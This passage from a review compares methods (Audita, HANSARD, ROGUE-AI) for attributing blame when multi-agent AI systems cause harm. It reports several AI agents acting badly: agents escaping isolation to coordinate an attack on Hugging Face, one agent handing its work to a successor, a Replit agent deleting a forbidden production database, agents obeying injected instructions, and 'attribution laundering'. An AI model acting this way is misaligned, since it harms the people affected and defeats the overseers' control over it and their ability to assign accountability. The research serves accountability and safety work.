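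The benchmark's labels are also open to question, because each identifies only one agent as responsible. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the logs, an agent whose role was to check or coordinate the others stayed silent during the decisive error, and the label identified a different agent. If the silent agent could have caught the error, its silence may also have been a cause.

### Audita: messages with a path to the harm

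Du and Chen's main proposal, Audita, allows for several causes and uses reruns to check them. It works in six steps:

1. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. Messages that fail verification don't count as evidence.
2. The operator defines the harm as a condition on the recorded state, and the program collects the verified messages that lead to it through these citations.
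3. A "production gate" removes any message whose intended effect didn't come about or didn't contribute to the state that made the harm true.
4. The program searches the remaining messages, and any required messages that agents failed to send, for causes under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. It grades each cause 1/*k*, as in *Team Plans*, and gives each agent the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages or omissions.
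5. It reruns the episode without each proposed cause, holding the chosen facts fixed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin.
6. Separately, it checks whether each agent broke a duty that the operator had registered. An agent is culpable only if it broke a duty and was also a cause.

In the joint launch, each factory's agent gets 1/2, as before. In the staggered launch, the gate removes the medicine launch because its waste came too late to contribute to the outage. The result for the speaker launch seems to depend on what the program reruns. Du and Chen describe rerunning only the messages that lead to the harm. This leaves out the medicine launch, so the village keeps its water in the rerun once the speaker launch is removed. But the village would still have lost its water at step 5 without the speaker launch, so passing this check doesn't prove that stopping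 that launch would have permanently prevented the outage.

Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner assigned each problem to three solvers, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. There were three sets of 480 cases, with deliberately introduced faults. The error score adds up the differences between each agent's reported responsibility and its true responsibility:

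| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Delete one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita without the duty check | 0.408 |
| Audita with the duty check, using the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita with the duty check, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

Without the duty check, Audita did no better than deleting one step at a time, so its improvement in this test came from that check and not from the Halpern-Pearl grading. The "true" responsibilities also follow Du and Chen's view that an agent that breaks no duty isn't culpable, which puts methods that ignore duties at a disadvantage. Even so, the Shapley value did better than Audita on the smallest model tested, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111.

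They also built a simulated facility with several robots, guided by 42 public accident records. Audita made no errors on any of the five causal structures they tested, including preemption, omission and redundant commands. For redundant commands, deleting one step at a time had an error of 1, because removing either command alone did not prevent the accident. In 300 accidents with no culprit, Audita assigned no blame, while the language-model judges always named a culprit, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none". These results are useful checks that the program computes what it is meant to compute, but weaker evidence that its definition of responsibility is right, since the known answers follow similar rules.

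In another experiment, a malicious agent made an innocent agent a real cause of harm by sending a harmful command only if a message from the innocent agent was present. This worked in all 600 simulated incidents, but the duty check never found the innocent agent culpable. Berreby and colleagues' distinction between causing an event and enabling a choice would also protect the innocent agent, because its message only enabled the attacker's decision.

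Du and Chen haven't tested Audita on physical robots or on systems in commercial use. Exact replay requires fixed models and controlled software, so Du and Chen propose repeated replays and confidence intervals for models that a company runs on its own servers. The method also misses anything the agents arrange outside the recorded channel. The search takes twice as long with each extra candidate and can handle only about eight candidates within a second.

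### HANSARD: many replays with agents suppressed

Sardianos and colleagues designed HANSARD so that it doesn't rely on agents to keep an honest record. It would record events at five points that agents can't avoid if they are to act: calls to the language model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, changes to stored memory and delegation of tasks. It would number the entries in each channel so that a missing one leaves a visible gap. Sardianos and colleagues present only a design and report no experiments.

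After an incident, investigators would replay the episode many times, both unchanged and with a chosen event or agent suppressed. The other agents can respond to the absence however they like. The effect of X is

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm | X suppressed).

Suppose the harm recurs in all of 100 unchanged replays and in 80 of 100 replays without one of the agents. The agent's estimated effect is 0.2, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.12 to 0.28. HANSARD counts the agent as a cause if the lower end of the interval is above a threshold that the investigators must state. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent would count as a cause here, but not with the same rates and only 20 replays of each kind, because the interval would then run from about 0.02 to 0.38.

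If suppressing X has little effect, investigators can repeat the comparison while holding other events at their recorded values, as in the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. They report how many events they had to hold fixed. If they find no cause, they report how far they searched and don't treat the result as clearing anyone. But when they try many combinations of fixed events, some intervals may lie above a low threshold by chance.

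Holding events fixed helps if a backup agent would have stepped in, but not in the joint launch, where both agents really did act. Sardianos and colleagues worry that agents could exploit this by spreading a harmful act among themselves until no single agent makes a difference, which they call attribution laundering. To detect it, they compare the effect of suppressing all the agents with the sum of their separate effects:

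ρ = (v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent)) / v(all agents).

| Case | Effect of suppressing each agent | Effect of suppressing all | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint launch | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Staggered launch, no water at step 5 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two launches that pollute the lake only together | 1, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| One launch and no other polluter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A planner instructs two workers, either of whom is enough | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

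A value near 1 shows that the group caused the harm even though no member was decisive. But it doesn't distinguish the joint launch from the staggered launch, in which only the speaker waste did the damage. The last row is more worrying, because one decisive planner hides the fact that the two workers are redundant. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how ρ behaves when some agents are redundant and others aren't. HANSARD would also divide responsibility by Shapley value, which doesn't distinguish the two launches either.

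Sardianos and colleagues propose that investigators claim causation only if replays support it, and name a responsible company or person only if independent recorders in separate organisations agree. They recommend making no causal claim if a provider has changed its model without notice, because replays may no longer represent the original agent.

Redundancy among many agents can make these calculations impractical. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR (2026), a research institute that investigated the attack, roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part. OpenAI said this figure was accurate (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). One agent handed its work to a successor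 as its computing budget ran low (Axios, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026). Removing any one participant would therefore probably have changed little, and each agent's separate effect would be close to zero. Testing every pair of participants would take 244,650 sets of replays and could still miss the redundancy if a third agent was ready to take over.

### Changing the situation instead of removing an agent

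Wang and colleagues tried another approach, called ROGUE-AI. Instead of removing an action, they change the part of the situation that a public report blames. In one case from 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database although the customer had forbidden changes. The report blames a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. In the replication, an agent fixes a bug and can run tests that erase part of the shared database. In a matched control, the tests use a temporary database, and everything else is the same. The effect of the blamed cause is the difference between the two harm rates:

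P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed).

Language-model agents collected 253 reports and built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Wang and colleagues then ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times in each condition. A program checked for harm by inspecting files, databases and messages, without relying on what the agents said. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. In 51 of the replications, none of the five models caused harm, but 39 of these produced the reported harm in later runs with older or weaker models, more turns or missing details restored. Wang and colleagues include these 39 in their overall reproduction rate of 89%.

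Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between root causes, such as acting on the wrong target, explained 18%. Differences between models explained only 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and some but not all of them did in 39.

Wang and colleagues changed one element at a time to find out why agents took the harmful step. Each model ran 7 to 11 replications in which it had already caused harm in at least two of three sessions, so the starting rates of harm are high. Changes involving a rule or a safe method apply only to replications that have one.

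| Change to the situation | Harm rate across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Add a neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| State the hazard after each tool output | 58–82% |
| State the hazard and its consequence after each tool output | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6; up to 62% for the others |
| Repeat the rule in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Provide a safe method without mentioning it in the task | 67–100% |
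| Mention the safe method in the task | 17–60% |

They also went back to the first harmful step in each of 208 sessions and let the same model choose again five times, with and without each change. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the harm rate by half or more and a neutral note didn't. In 62 of these, two or more changes did so. The most common explanations were that the task asked for the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53). Only 14 sessions involved a slip that the model seldom repeated.

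The agent's action can still be a cause despite these results. In the Replit replication, the data survives if the agent doesn't run the tests, and it also survives if the tests use a temporary database. The agent's action and the database setup are therefore both but-for causes, and under the NESS test they belong to the same sufficient set, like the medicine launch and the broken treatment plant. But blaming the action alone and switching to another model would be a mistake, since the new agent would often do the same thing in the same situation. In many cases, separating the databases or rewording the task would be more effective.

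The model still matters for some kinds of harm. When the hazard was an instruction hidden in a web page, an email or another untrusted source, harm rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 28% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 42 of the 208 harmful sessions, the agent saw the hazard and usually acted anyway, whatever Wang and colleagues changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash account for 37 of these sessions, so it seems fair to blame the model more in such cases. The 2% figure comes from five recent models and one set of incidents, and could be higher for a wider range of models.

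Wang and colleagues' experiments test the general causal claim that a hazard can lead current agents to cause the reported harm. They can't establish what caused the original loss at Replit or in any other reported incident. An investigator would need the log of the original session to do that, but public reports seldom include the model's version, its instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful action.
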